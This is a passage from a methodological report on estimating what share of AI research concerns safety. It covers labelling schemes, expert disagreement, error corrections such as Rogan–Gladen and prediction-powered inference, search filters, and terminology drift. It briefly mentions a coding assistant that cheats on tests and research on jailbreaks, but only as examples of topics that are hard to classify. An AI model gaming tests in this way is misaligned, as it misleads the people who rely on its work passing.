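Analysts can deal with overlap by changing the form of the label. Suppose that, of 1,000 papers, 30 are only about safety, 600 are only about capabilities, 350 are about neither, and 20 serve both aims, as the InstructGPT paper does. The next table shows how each form of label would treat the InstructGPT paper and what ratio it would produce if it treated all 20 papers the same way. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 3, and papers with only one aim get a 3 for that aim.

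| Design | Label for the InstructGPT paper | Ratio of safety to capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One class, favouring safety | Safety | 50 to 600, or 1 to 12 |
| One class, favouring capabilities | Capabilities | 30 to 620, or 1 to 21 |
| Several labels | Safety and capabilities | 50 to 620, or 1 to 12 |
| Two scores | Safety 2, capabilities 3 | 130 to 1,860, or 1 to 14 |

If each paper gets only one label, the ratio of safety to capability papers depends on the rule for doubtful cases, which readers may never notice. Silva and Oduro's screen favoured ethics or safety in such cases, while Georgetown's rules favour "not safety". If the conference tracker had counted its 457 alignment-training papers as general capabilities, safety's share would have been 3.4% instead of 4.2%.

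Allowing several labels removes the need for that rule and shows how many papers belong to both classes. The totals add up to more than the number of papers, so analysts must report the overlap or divide the credit for shared papers. In the table, this design gives almost the same ratio as favouring safety, because adding 20 papers to 600 makes little difference. The effect could be much larger in practice. If 5% of the 53,466 papers outside the tracker's safety class should also have a safety label, the number of safety papers would more than double, and their share would rise from 4.2% to 9%.

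Separate safety and capability scores can distinguish a paper that gives equal attention to both aims from one that mentions safety only briefly. But adding up safety scores across papers treats three papers that score 1 as equal to one that scores 3, which is hard to justify. Labellers may also struggle to apply the scores consistently, since Silva and Oduro's two models agreed much less about how central a concern was than about which papers to keep.

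Allowing several labels per paper is probably the best default for a large collection. It is easier for the labeller than assigning scores, and an analyst who needs a single class can later apply either rule to the overlapping papers and report both ratios. Starting with single-class labels would mean relabelling the papers to find the overlap.

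## How far experts disagree about what counts as safety

Every accuracy score for a safety classifier depends on human labels, and experts often disagree about them. In the clearest measurement, from Georgetown, staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory and a second group of researchers agreed on the labels for 75% of 256 articles.

Georgetown did not publish a Cohen's kappa, so any correction for chance agreement has to rest on an assumption about how common the safety label was. If 31% of the 256 articles concerned safety, as in the classifier's test, and both sides used the label equally often, chance agreement would be 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%:

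kappa = (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.42

If half the articles concerned safety, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.50. This kappa and the one for a 31% safety share are illustrative, but both count as moderate agreement on the usual scale. With the 31% share, when one side called an article safety research, the other would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

Two other studies allow a rough comparison:

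| Study | Labellers | Papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown | Staff and other researchers | 256 | 75% | 0.42 to 0.50 (estimated) |
| Roytburg and Miller | Two people | 120 | 93% | About 0.85 (estimated) |
| *From Interpretability to Control* | One person and each of two language models | 144 | 92% and 91%, over six topics | 0.53 and 0.51, for safety |

The high agreement in Roytburg and Miller's study may reflect an easier task. Their labellers apparently decided only whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics, so they could not disagree about which. Roytburg and Miller also seem to have labelled the papers themselves, and having written the definition, they would have shared an unwritten understanding of it.

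Experts can agree more often than Georgetown's researchers did and still have a much lower kappa. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 568 criticisms in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms, but kappa was 0.12, probably because they accepted about 90% of them as correct.

### Why disagreement limits a classifier's score

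Suppose two experts, A and B, label 100 papers and agree on 75. A classifier that reproduces B's labels exactly will score only 75% against A's labels.

Now suppose that A labelled a random half of the test papers and B labelled the other half. An abstract doesn't show who labelled it, so a classifier can match the labels on all 75 papers where the experts agree, but on average only half of the other 25. Its highest expected score is therefore 87.5%. A classifier that got 71 of the 75 agreed papers right would score 83.5% on average, and most of its apparent errors would come from the experts' disagreement.

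As Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test*, this ceiling varies between tasks, and without knowing it a reader cannot tell whether a score is good or poor. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a general limit for any number of labellers. If there is a true label, and one labeller being right never makes another less likely to be right, then:

average accuracy of the labellers ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

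The average agreement includes each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves. For two people who agree 75% of the time, the average is therefore 87.5%, and the limit is its square root, about 94%. When there are only two possible labels, direct counting gives a tighter limit of 87.5%.

The ceiling on a classifier's score differs from the rate at which experts agree with each other. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a case in which models reached an F1 of 67% and people reached 57% on the same labels. It also calculates that if the correct label for each item is only 60% certain, anyone's expected accuracy is 60%, and a test may fail to distinguish an expert from a novice. Uncertain labels may partly explain why crowd workers and GPT-3 scored so similarly on Riedel and Deibel's database.

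A classifier can match its test labels more often than experts match each other if it learns the habits of the people who labelled the test. Georgetown's classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of its validation articles, while other Georgetown researchers matched them on 75% of the articles that both groups labelled. The two samples differ, so the comparison is loose. But the staff used their own labels to write the classifier's rules, so it would probably score lower against their colleagues' labels.

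### Careless errors, vague definitions and real differences

Two labellers could disagree about the invented abstract on a grader that detects tampering for different reasons. One might be tired and overlook the sentence about tampering. Two careful labellers might disagree because the definition does not say how to label a paper that also aims to build a better product. Or they might both understand the definition but disagree about whether a coding assistant that cheats on tests is a safety problem or an ordinary defect.

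Training reduces careless errors, though fatigue will always cause some. It also reduces disagreement caused by vague definitions, if someone first settles what the definitions mean. *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics* (2025) recommends measuring agreement repeatedly, first to improve the task design and later to monitor trained labellers. More skilled labellers cannot make up for bad categories. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found its lowest agreement, a kappa of 0.13, in a Kenyan dataset whose creators had recruited local fact-checkers. It treats such low agreement as evidence about the categories rather than the labellers.

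Some disagreements between experts reflect real differences in approach. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, because they worked from different clinical frameworks. AI researchers also work from different frameworks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that somebody can be held accountable after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for problems the two fields could work on together, but they accept that some of the disagreements are irreducible.

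Training can teach people to apply a definition they reject. Silva and Oduro, for example, argue that safety is impossible while anti-Black harm goes unaddressed, yet they used a definition that puts most work on racial bias outside safety. A well-trained team could therefore reach a high kappa without settling what safety should include. Another well-trained team using a different definition would still produce different labels, as the comparison of 4,317 shared papers showed.

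An analyst can find out why labellers disagree by asking them to give reasons and to relabel some papers a few weeks later. Labellers who change their own answers were probably careless or unsure. If labellers keep their answers but cite different rules, the definition needs work. If they cite the same rule but one of them thinks the rule is wrong, giving the labellers more training won't help.

### Several labels per paper

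Many studies have only one labeller. In the ethics and safety comparison, one author labelled all 3,550 papers, choosing up to three categories for each from long lists. Shuffling the papers and categories reduced order effects, but it could not show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

Taking the majority of several independent labels reduces careless errors. If three people are each right 85% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time. The gain is smaller if a vague rule misleads them all in the same way. When the labellers really disagree about what counts as safety, the majority only shows which view was more common on the panel.

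Analysts can keep the spread of labels instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose three experts label 100 papers:

| Experts who say "safety" | Papers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 0 | 55 |

A majority vote gives a safety share of 30%. Counting only unanimous papers gives 20%, and counting every paper that at least one expert labels as safety gives 45%. Publishing all the labels lets readers see how much of the estimate depends on contested papers. The analyst can also train a classifier on the proportion of experts who labelled each paper as safety, so that it learns to score a contested paper 0.67 or 0.33.

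Three labels per paper give only a rough idea of how divided experts are. If experts are evenly split on a paper, its three labels will all match a quarter of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this kind of bias for emotion labels, on which people also disagree a great deal.

### Settling disputes with the models' answers in view

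Another remedy is adjudication, in which somebody reviews the disputed papers and chooses a final label. *From Interpretability to Control* used it for 144 papers from the TrustNLP workshop, which covers trustworthy language processing. One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract. Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 did the same with the same category definitions. A paper could belong to several of the six topics. These were the kappas between the author and each model before the review:

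| Topic | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nova Lite 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Privacy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Robustness and adversarial attacks | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Explainability | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Truthfulness | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Safety had the lowest agreement with both models. The instructions probably contributed, because they put jailbreaks and red-teaming under robustness but safety guardrails and harmful content under safety. A paper on red-teaming a chatbot to expose harmful content fits both descriptions. For at least five papers on attacks, red-teaming or refusals, the author chose only robustness while both models added safety, and these differences remained after the review.

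All three labellers agreed completely on 87 papers. The author then reviewed the other 57 alongside the models' suggestions, and changed a label when a model's reasoning seemed better. After this review, the reported kappas over all topics were 0.79 with Claude and 0.72 with Nova. The simple averages of the six earlier kappas were 0.74 and 0.70. The earlier and later figures are not quite the same statistic, but they suggest the review raised agreement slightly.

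A rise in agreement after a person sees the model's answers is weak evidence that the labels improved. Suppose a person and a model each label 20 of 100 papers as safety and agree on 84 papers, for a kappa of 0.5. The person then sees the model's answers and switches to the model's label on 8 of the 16 disputed papers, four in each direction. Agreement rises to 92 papers and kappa to 0.75. Both figures would be the same whether the person was correcting mistakes or deferring to persuasive explanations.

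The kappas from before the review therefore measure reliability better, even if the final labels are more accurate. A second expert who labelled the disputed papers without seeing the earlier answers would provide a more independent check.

### Testing whether a model can stand in for an expert

If experts disagree, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match any one of them perfectly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the model agrees with a group of people about as well as its members agree with each other. Their test works as follows:

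1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
2. The analyst leaves out one person. For each item, the analyst calculates how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
3. The analyst counts how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
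4. A statistical test checks whether the model's proportion is higher than the person's proportion minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of the model, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the people are experts.
5. The analyst repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose a test with 100 papers leaves out expert C. The model is closer to the other experts on 10 papers, C is closer on 16, and they tie on 74. The model therefore does at least as well as C on 84% of papers, and C does at least as well as the model on 90%. The model still wins, because 84% is well above 70%, which is C's 90% minus 20 points. Passing therefore shows that a model is an acceptable substitute given its cost, even though it may not be as good as an expert.

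Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, none of which involved classifying research papers. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompting. Omar and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, later developed a version of the test that does not require the same people to label every item. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt.

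The original test can pass a useless program when safety papers are rare. If all three experts recognise the same four safety papers in a sample of 100, a program that always answers "not safety" would do worse than each expert on four papers and equally well on 96, so it would pass easily. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels. The newer test avoids the problem by replacing one person's labels with the model's and checking how much the panel's agreement falls, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. In this example, alpha would drop from 1 to about 0.49, and the program would fail.

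Both tests require at least three human labels per paper. Georgetown, Roytburg and Miller, Silva and Oduro, and the TrustNLP review all had fewer. At three minutes per paper, three experts could each label the same 100 papers in only 15 hours of combined work. The results would be much better evidence than agreement between two models, although the tests can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the experts.

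The result also depends on who the experts are. A model could pass with a panel of mostly alignment researchers while disagreeing badly with the few ethics researchers on it. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group of experts when the groups' perspectives matter. For safety labels, that would mean having at least three alignment researchers and at least three ethics researchers label the same papers.

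## Precision, recall and the estimated share of safety research

Once an analyst has decided whose labels to treat as correct, it is possible to calculate how a classifier's mistakes change the share of safety research it reports. The classifier flags (labels as safety) most of the true safety papers, but it also flags some of the others:

observed share = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

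The base rate is the true share, and solving for it gives:

base rate = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Medical researchers have long used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same correction can estimate the share of safety research from a classifier's labels. If a classifier flags 8% of papers as safety research, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the estimated true share is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 6.8%.

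With the same error rates, other true shares would produce these results:

| True share | Reported share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 6% | 7.3% | 74% |
| 17% | 17% | 90% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 95% |

At a true share of about 17%, the false positives and the missed papers cancel out. Below that, the reported share is too high.

If the true share rose from 1% to 6%, the reported share would rise from 2.9% to 7.3%, so sixfold growth would look like 2.5-fold growth. The reported rise of 4.4 percentage points would be much closer to the true rise of 5. False positives add almost the same amount to the reported share in both years, so subtracting one year's share from the other nearly removes their effect, while dividing one by the other does not.

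The correction recovers the true relative growth only if the analyst knows the false-positive rate very accurately. If the true rate is 2% but the analyst assumes 1.5%, the corrected shares are 1.6% and 6.5%, a fourfold rise. If the analyst assumes 2.5%, they are 0.4% and 5.5%, a nearly 13-fold rise. With any of these three rates, the corrected share rises by about five percentage points.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, faced the same problem when they estimated how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. They found that the false-positive rate matters far more than recall when the content is this rare. If 0.1% of views go to such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged views mistakes. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction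 once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured share.

By that rule, Silva and Oduro's share of 6.4% for 2025 would need correcting if their false-positive rate were 0.64% or more. Their 0.5% for 2020 would need it at only 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000 papers. To show by random sampling that the rate was below 0.05%, experts would have to check about 6,000 non-safety papers without finding a mistake, when the whole collection for 2020 has only 6,946 papers. It would be much easier to have them read the 34 papers labelled as safety that year and calculate the precision, because:

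base rate = observed share × precision / recall

The analyst would still need an estimate of recall.

### Georgetown's validation scores

On its validation set, the Emerging Technology Observatory's classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. These scores and its macro-averaged F1 imply that the set contained about 224 non-safety articles for every 100 safety articles, and that the classifier wrongly labelled about 29.4 of those 224 as safety research, a false-positive rate of 13.1%.

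On the validation set, the classifier flagged 79.8% of safety articles and 13.1% of other articles. At those rates, if 2% of AI articles concerned safety, it would flag about 14% of all AI articles (0.798 × 0.02 + 0.131 × 0.98). It would flag 13% even if none concerned safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that it flagged about 2%.

Putting the observed 2% into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a true share of about −17%, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* notes that the formula is valid only if the observed share is at least as high as the false-positive rate. That paper uses the formula to correct a model's judgements of whether two review comments are similar, and sets the result to zero when this condition fails. Here, however, a zero would mean that there is no AI safety research.

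Using rounded scores in this calculation changes the false-positive rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point. Sampling error matters more. If the validation set had about 290 non-safety articles, the rate could plausibly be between 9% and 17%, which is still far too high. The validation scores therefore do not apply to the full corpus.

The most likely reason is that Georgetown's staff gathered articles that might concern safety rather than choosing them at random. Many of the non-safety articles they labelled therefore probably resembled safety research, such as a paper that mentions robustness but is mainly about accuracy. The full corpus has far more papers that are easy to reject, such as one on detecting crop disease. Since the classifier flags only about 2% of the corpus, its false-positive rate there cannot be much above 2%, which is less than a sixth of the rate in the validation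 set.

Precision measured on a set where 31% of the articles concern safety is a poor guide to precision in a corpus where perhaps 2% do. Assuming that the precision carries over gives an estimate of 2% × 0.731 / 0.798, or 1.8%, which looks reasonable but is unreliable.

If the recall of 79.8% does hold in the full corpus, the true share depends on the unknown false-positive rate as follows:

| False-positive rate in the corpus | True share, if 2% are flagged | Precision |
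|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 25% |

Experts could tell these cases apart by reading 200 randomly chosen articles that the classifier flagged. This would measure precision to within about seven percentage points.

### Safety papers that never reach the classifier

Analysts often narrow a collection with a search before labelling it. Any safety papers the search misses never reach the classifier, which lowers overall recall, but a test of the classifier alone would not show the loss.

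In a 2026 project, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety used Claude to build a searchable database of safety papers published since 2020. Claude first gathered about 350 papers from searches and existing lists. The trader then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the 350. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of these as safety papers, read them, and recorded a summary and topic tags for each. The database now holds almost 4,000 papers.

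Claude's labels should be more reliable than labels based on titles and abstracts because Claude reads the papers, but it never receives a safety paper that cites only two of the original 350. If 60% of safety papers cited at least three of the 350, and Claude recognised 95% of the ones it received, overall recall would be 57%. A test of Claude's labels on the 8,000 papers would measure only the 95%.

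The citation rule also makes the search less likely to reach a paper from 2020 than a similar one from 2025, because the older paper can cite only the starting papers that existed by then. The trader suspects that the database is missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular. This matters little for finding datasets or related work, which was the project's purpose, but a yearly count would probably exaggerate the field's growth. The database also can't be used to estimate what share of AI research concerns safety, because its 8,000 papers are not a sample of AI research.

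Keyword filters have the same weakness. If Roytburg and Miller's keywords matched only 70% of the safety papers in their full collection, even a perfect language model could not raise overall recall above 70%.

A filter can miss safety articles without biasing their share of AI research. Georgetown's safety classifier is applied only to articles that its AI classifier has accepted. In one test, a version of the AI classifier found 87% of AI papers. If it found safety articles at the same rate, the combined recall would be 0.87 × 0.798, or 69%. The count of safety articles would be too low, but the share would barely change because the filter would also remove 13% of the other AI articles from the total. The share would be too low only if the filter missed safety articles more often than other AI articles. This is plausible for subjects such as the oversight of medical algorithms, where abstracts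 may contain little about AI methods.

A share estimated from ten conferences can be accurate for those conferences but wrong for AI research as a whole, which also includes journals, workshops and preprints. The bias is easier to predict when an analyst leaves out a source that mostly contains safety research, because the estimate will probably be too low. For example, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered Anthropic's main research page but not its separate alignment blog.

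### Correcting the share with a random sample

Analysts can avoid borrowing error rates from a different set of papers by having experts label a random sample of the collection itself. A method called prediction-powered inference uses the sample to measure the classifier's average error and then subtracts it. If a safety label counts as 1 and any other label as 0:

corrected share = observed share − average of (classifier's label − experts' label)

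For example, a classifier flags 8% of 50,000 papers as safety research. Experts label a random 1,000 of the 50,000 and find 68 safety papers. The classifier flagged 60 of these and missed 8, and it also flagged 20 papers that are not about safety. It therefore overcounted by 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points, and the corrected share is 6.8%. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.1 points in each direction. With the experts' labels alone, it would extend about 1.6 points, and the experts would need to label more than twice as many papers to narrow it to 1.1.

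Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the same kind of random sample to estimate recall and the false-positive rate. In the example, the Rogan–Gladen interval would extend about 1.2 points in each direction.

When safety papers are rare, the basic form of prediction-powered inference improves on the experts' labels alone only if the sample contains fewer classifier mistakes than safety papers. In the example, there were 28 mistakes and 68 safety papers. With the false-positive rate from Georgetown's validation set and a true share of 2%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 130 mistakes and only 20 safety papers, so the analyst would do better using the experts' labels alone. Chen and colleagues describe a refined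 version that gives the classifier's labels less weight when they are less informative.

A random sample may contain very few safety papers. To get more, experts can read flagged papers at a higher rate, as long as the analyst adjusts the estimate for this. With the same budget of 1,000 papers, they might read 500 of the 4,000 flagged papers and 500 of the 46,000 others. If 375 of the flagged papers and 4 of the others concern safety, the estimated total is 3,000 + 368 = 3,368 papers, or 6.7% of the collection. The interval would be narrower, at about 0.8 points in each direction. Most of the uncertainty comes from those 4 papers, since each represents 92 papers.

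Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to comparisons, such as whether safety's share differs between countries. It gives each paper that the experts read an adjusted label:

adjusted label = classifier's label + (experts' label − classifier's label) / chance that the experts read the paper

Papers the experts did not read keep the classifier's label. If the experts read one paper in 50 and reject a paper the classifier flagged, its adjusted label is 1 − 50 = −49. This large negative number offsets similar mistakes among the papers nobody checked. The analyst can then use the adjusted labels in an ordinary statistical model. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and reports little bias across 18 labelling tasks, but warns that the method can be sensitive to errors in the experts' labels.

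Corrections can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a language model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of UK police incident logs. A correction based on human review lowered this estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the Rogan–Gladen correction reduced the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%.

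The corrected share still depends on whose labels the analyst uses. In *AraCrypto-ML*, the corrected share of educational posts was 19.5% with the final reference labels, but 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's. If alignment researchers and ethics researchers labelled papers separately, their labels could lead to equally different estimates of the share of safety research, even with the same classifier.

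Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the share as a range when some papers have no single correct label. The analyst counts every ambiguous paper as not safety to get a lower bound, then as safety to get an upper bound. If 40 papers in 1,000 are clearly about safety and 30 are ambiguous, the share is between 4% and 7%. To save expert time, Nakamura's team uses disagreement between language models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then corrects those predictions with a random sample that people have reviewed.

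Small or unrepresentative samples limit all these methods. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, the interval for the corrected difference between two conditions ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, too wide to support a conclusion. Prediction-powered inference could not help, because it would have required assuming that errors measured on a separate set of examples also applied to the target data. Georgetown's validation scores show that this kind of assumption can fail badly.

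Correction methods can also miss real differences, as Baumann and colleagues found when they tested them on hypotheses from social science. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels produced a false difference in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced these errors, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time overall, less often than any method that used a model.

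Chen and colleagues studied the estimate of a single average, while Baumann and colleagues tested for differences between groups, which are harder to detect, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A sample of 1,000 papers may be large enough to correct the estimate of safety's overall share but too small to show whether that share differs between two countries.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

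If analysts do not correct their results, those results depend heavily on which model they chose. The best models that Baumann and colleagues tested led to wrong statistical conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models for about half. Even when a model's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was usually wrong. For the effects that GPT-4o correctly detected, only 2.7% of the estimates were within 10% of the true size.

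These errors were accidental, but someone who wanted a particular answer could also get it deliberately by trying different models and prompts. In 94% of the cases where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced one. Where there was a real difference, some combination reversed its direction in 68% of cases. A reader who saw only the chosen result could not detect this.

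In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) relabelled data from two published studies. The first had used human graders' scores of pupils' essays to estimate that a literacy programme had an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the same essays, the same statistical method gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The second had found that news reports on Russian state television tend to credit officials with good economic news. Labels from some models confirmed this finding, while labels from others suggested that the reports tend to blame officials for bad news.

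Their simulation shows that a highly accurate labeller can still produce a poor estimate. The true effect was 1.0, and a labeller that was 85% accurate and made random mistakes produced an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate produced 0.37 and 1.43, because each missed cases mainly in one of the two groups being compared. Comparisons between countries carry the same risk. If the true share of safety research were 4% in each of two countries, a classifier with a recall of 90% for one and 60% for the other would give estimates of 3.6% and 2.4%, even with no false positives.

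The evidence on how much prompt wording matters is mixed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also finds that equivalent prompts produce unstable labels, and that majority voting across several prompts only partly solves the problem.

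Baumann and colleagues attribute less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions to the style of prompt. But their analysis held labelling accuracy constant, so it left out any effect a better prompt has by making the labels more accurate. Nakamura and colleagues, who used more recent models, found that explicit classification rules improved agreement with people more than techniques such as giving the model a role did. For safety labels, clear rules for subjects like robustness and interpretability are therefore probably more useful than telling the model that it is an expert.

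Most of this evidence comes from social science, and some of the models are old, so the error rates may not apply to current models labelling AI papers. Analysts can check by choosing several models and prompts in advance and reporting the estimated share of safety research from each. Silva and Oduro ran a second model, but with the same prompts.

### The published shares

None of the projects in the table below corrected its estimated share of safety research for labelling errors. They also didn't publish expert labels for a random sample of their whole collections, which an outsider would need to make the correction. The table leaves out projects that produced only lists or counts, and studies of what particular companies publish.

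| Project | Collection | Years | What counts as safety | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | English-language AI articles of all kinds | 2017–2022 | Broad, including robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment | 2% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | Same | 2018–2023 | Same | About 2% |
| ETO, current Almanac | Same, with revised data sources | 2019–2024 | Same | About 3% (calculated from its counts) |
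| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | Broad, including robustness, interpretability and alignment | 2.8%, or 3.4% with papers that mix safety and ethics |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow, covering misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems, plus general interpretability | 3.1% overall, rising from 0.5% to 6.4% |
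| Conference tracker | 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 (no NeurIPS for 2026) | Narrow, covering frontier models and misalignment | 4.2% overall, rising from 0.3% to 8.3% |

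## How changing terminology affects classifiers over time

A classifier's recall and false-positive rate on one year's papers may not hold for another year's, because AI researchers keep changing what they study and what they call it. Drift is any change in vocabulary, topics or category boundaries that alters a classifier's errors. It can make safety research appear to grow or shrink when it has not, or hide real growth.

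Research topics sometimes get new names. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used the method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but its abstract contains neither that phrase nor the acronym. A search of abstracts for "RLHF" would find many later papers on the method but miss this one.

New topics also appear after a classifier is trained. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards, became a large research subject only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A classifier trained on papers from 2020 would have had few or no examples of jailbreak research to learn from.

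Words can take on new meanings. In a 2014 paper on machine translation, "alignment" usually means matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation, while in a 2025 paper on chatbots it usually means getting a model to do what people want. Silva and Oduro add that the word can refer to lining up images, and they give such ambiguities as their reason for using a language model instead of keywords.

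The definition of safety research can also change after a paper is published. Silva and Oduro note that older technical agendas, such as one from 2022, counted robustness as safety. Their own 2026 rules count it for language models but not for narrow image models. A 2019 paper on the robustness of image classifiers could therefore be safety research under the older definition but not the newer one.

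*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses standard statistical terms for such changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, as when papers adopt new vocabulary. In concept drift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when the definition of safety changes. Label shift is a change in how common each label is, such as a rise in safety's share of research. Analysts are trying to measure this label shift while the other two kinds of change alter their classifier's errors.

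### Keyword lists and trained classifiers

A keyword list works best on papers from around the time it was written. CSET's 2019 list for finding AI research, for example, did much worse on papers from 2010 than on those from 2019. A list written at the end of a period will tend to miss older terms and so exaggerate growth, while one written at the start will tend to miss newer terms and understate it.

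Trained classifiers have a similar problem. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, trained GPT-2 to tell from an abstract whether a paper had appeared at AAAI or ICML, two AI conferences. They varied the age of the training papers and tested each version on both old and new papers:

| Training papers | F1 on papers from 2009–2011 | F1 on papers from 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
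| 2009–2011 | 79 | 72 |
| 2018–2020 | 72 | 85 |

Training on the older papers lowered scores on new papers by 13 points, and training on the newer ones lowered scores on old papers by 7 points. Retraining a safety classifier only on recent examples could therefore improve its labels for 2025 papers and worsen those for 2018 papers. Across the eight tasks that Luu and colleagues studied, the loss over five years ranged from 1 point, for restaurant reviews, to 40, for guessing politicians' parties from their tweets.

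Holzinger and Colletti found smaller losses when they trained classifiers to sort arXiv papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject categories. Their classifiers built on fixed embeddings had an AUC of 97% to 98% on papers from the training period and lost about 3 points on later papers. Two other models they tested lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the small losses to the embeddings, which already captured a paper's topic.

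Safety research is probably harder to track than a broad subject category because its topics are newer and there is less agreement about what it includes. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks papers. If every paper's score rose by 0.1, the AUC would not change, but more papers would pass a fixed threshold and the reported share of safety papers would increase.

When safety is fashionable, more abstracts may mention it as background or motivation for papers that don't study it, which can mislead a classifier. In *Drift Inspector*, Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract each abstract's contributions before they looked for trends, to separate them from this other material. They found that papers at the language-processing conference EMNLP moved over six years from classic tasks towards subjects such as reasoning, a shift they say is less clear in counts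 of keywords or whole abstracts. Extracting contributions could also help with safety labels based on topic, but it would be unsuitable for labels based on motive because it removes the sentences that state the motive.

### Rules that use the publication year

Some of the rules behind the Emerging Technology Observatory's safety classifier depend on an article's publication date, so the rules could create part of any trend in the results.

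Suppose one rule votes "not safety" for every article published before 2019 and is right 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 against safety. An abstract's wording gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of safety. If the article appeared in 2019, the year rule abstains and the weak label is 0.75. If an article with the same abstract appeared in 2018, the odds become 3 to 4 and the weak label falls to 0.43. The two articles fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold although their abstracts are identical.

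The final classifier learns from these weak labels. If publication year is one of its inputs, it can learn the jump between 2018 and 2019 directly. If it receives only text, it may associate safety with words typical of recent papers, such as "large language model", which would spread the jump over several years.

A rule based on publication year can make individual labels more accurate, since safety papers are more common in recent years. It is a bad way to measure growth, though, because it builds in some of the growth that the analyst wants to measure.

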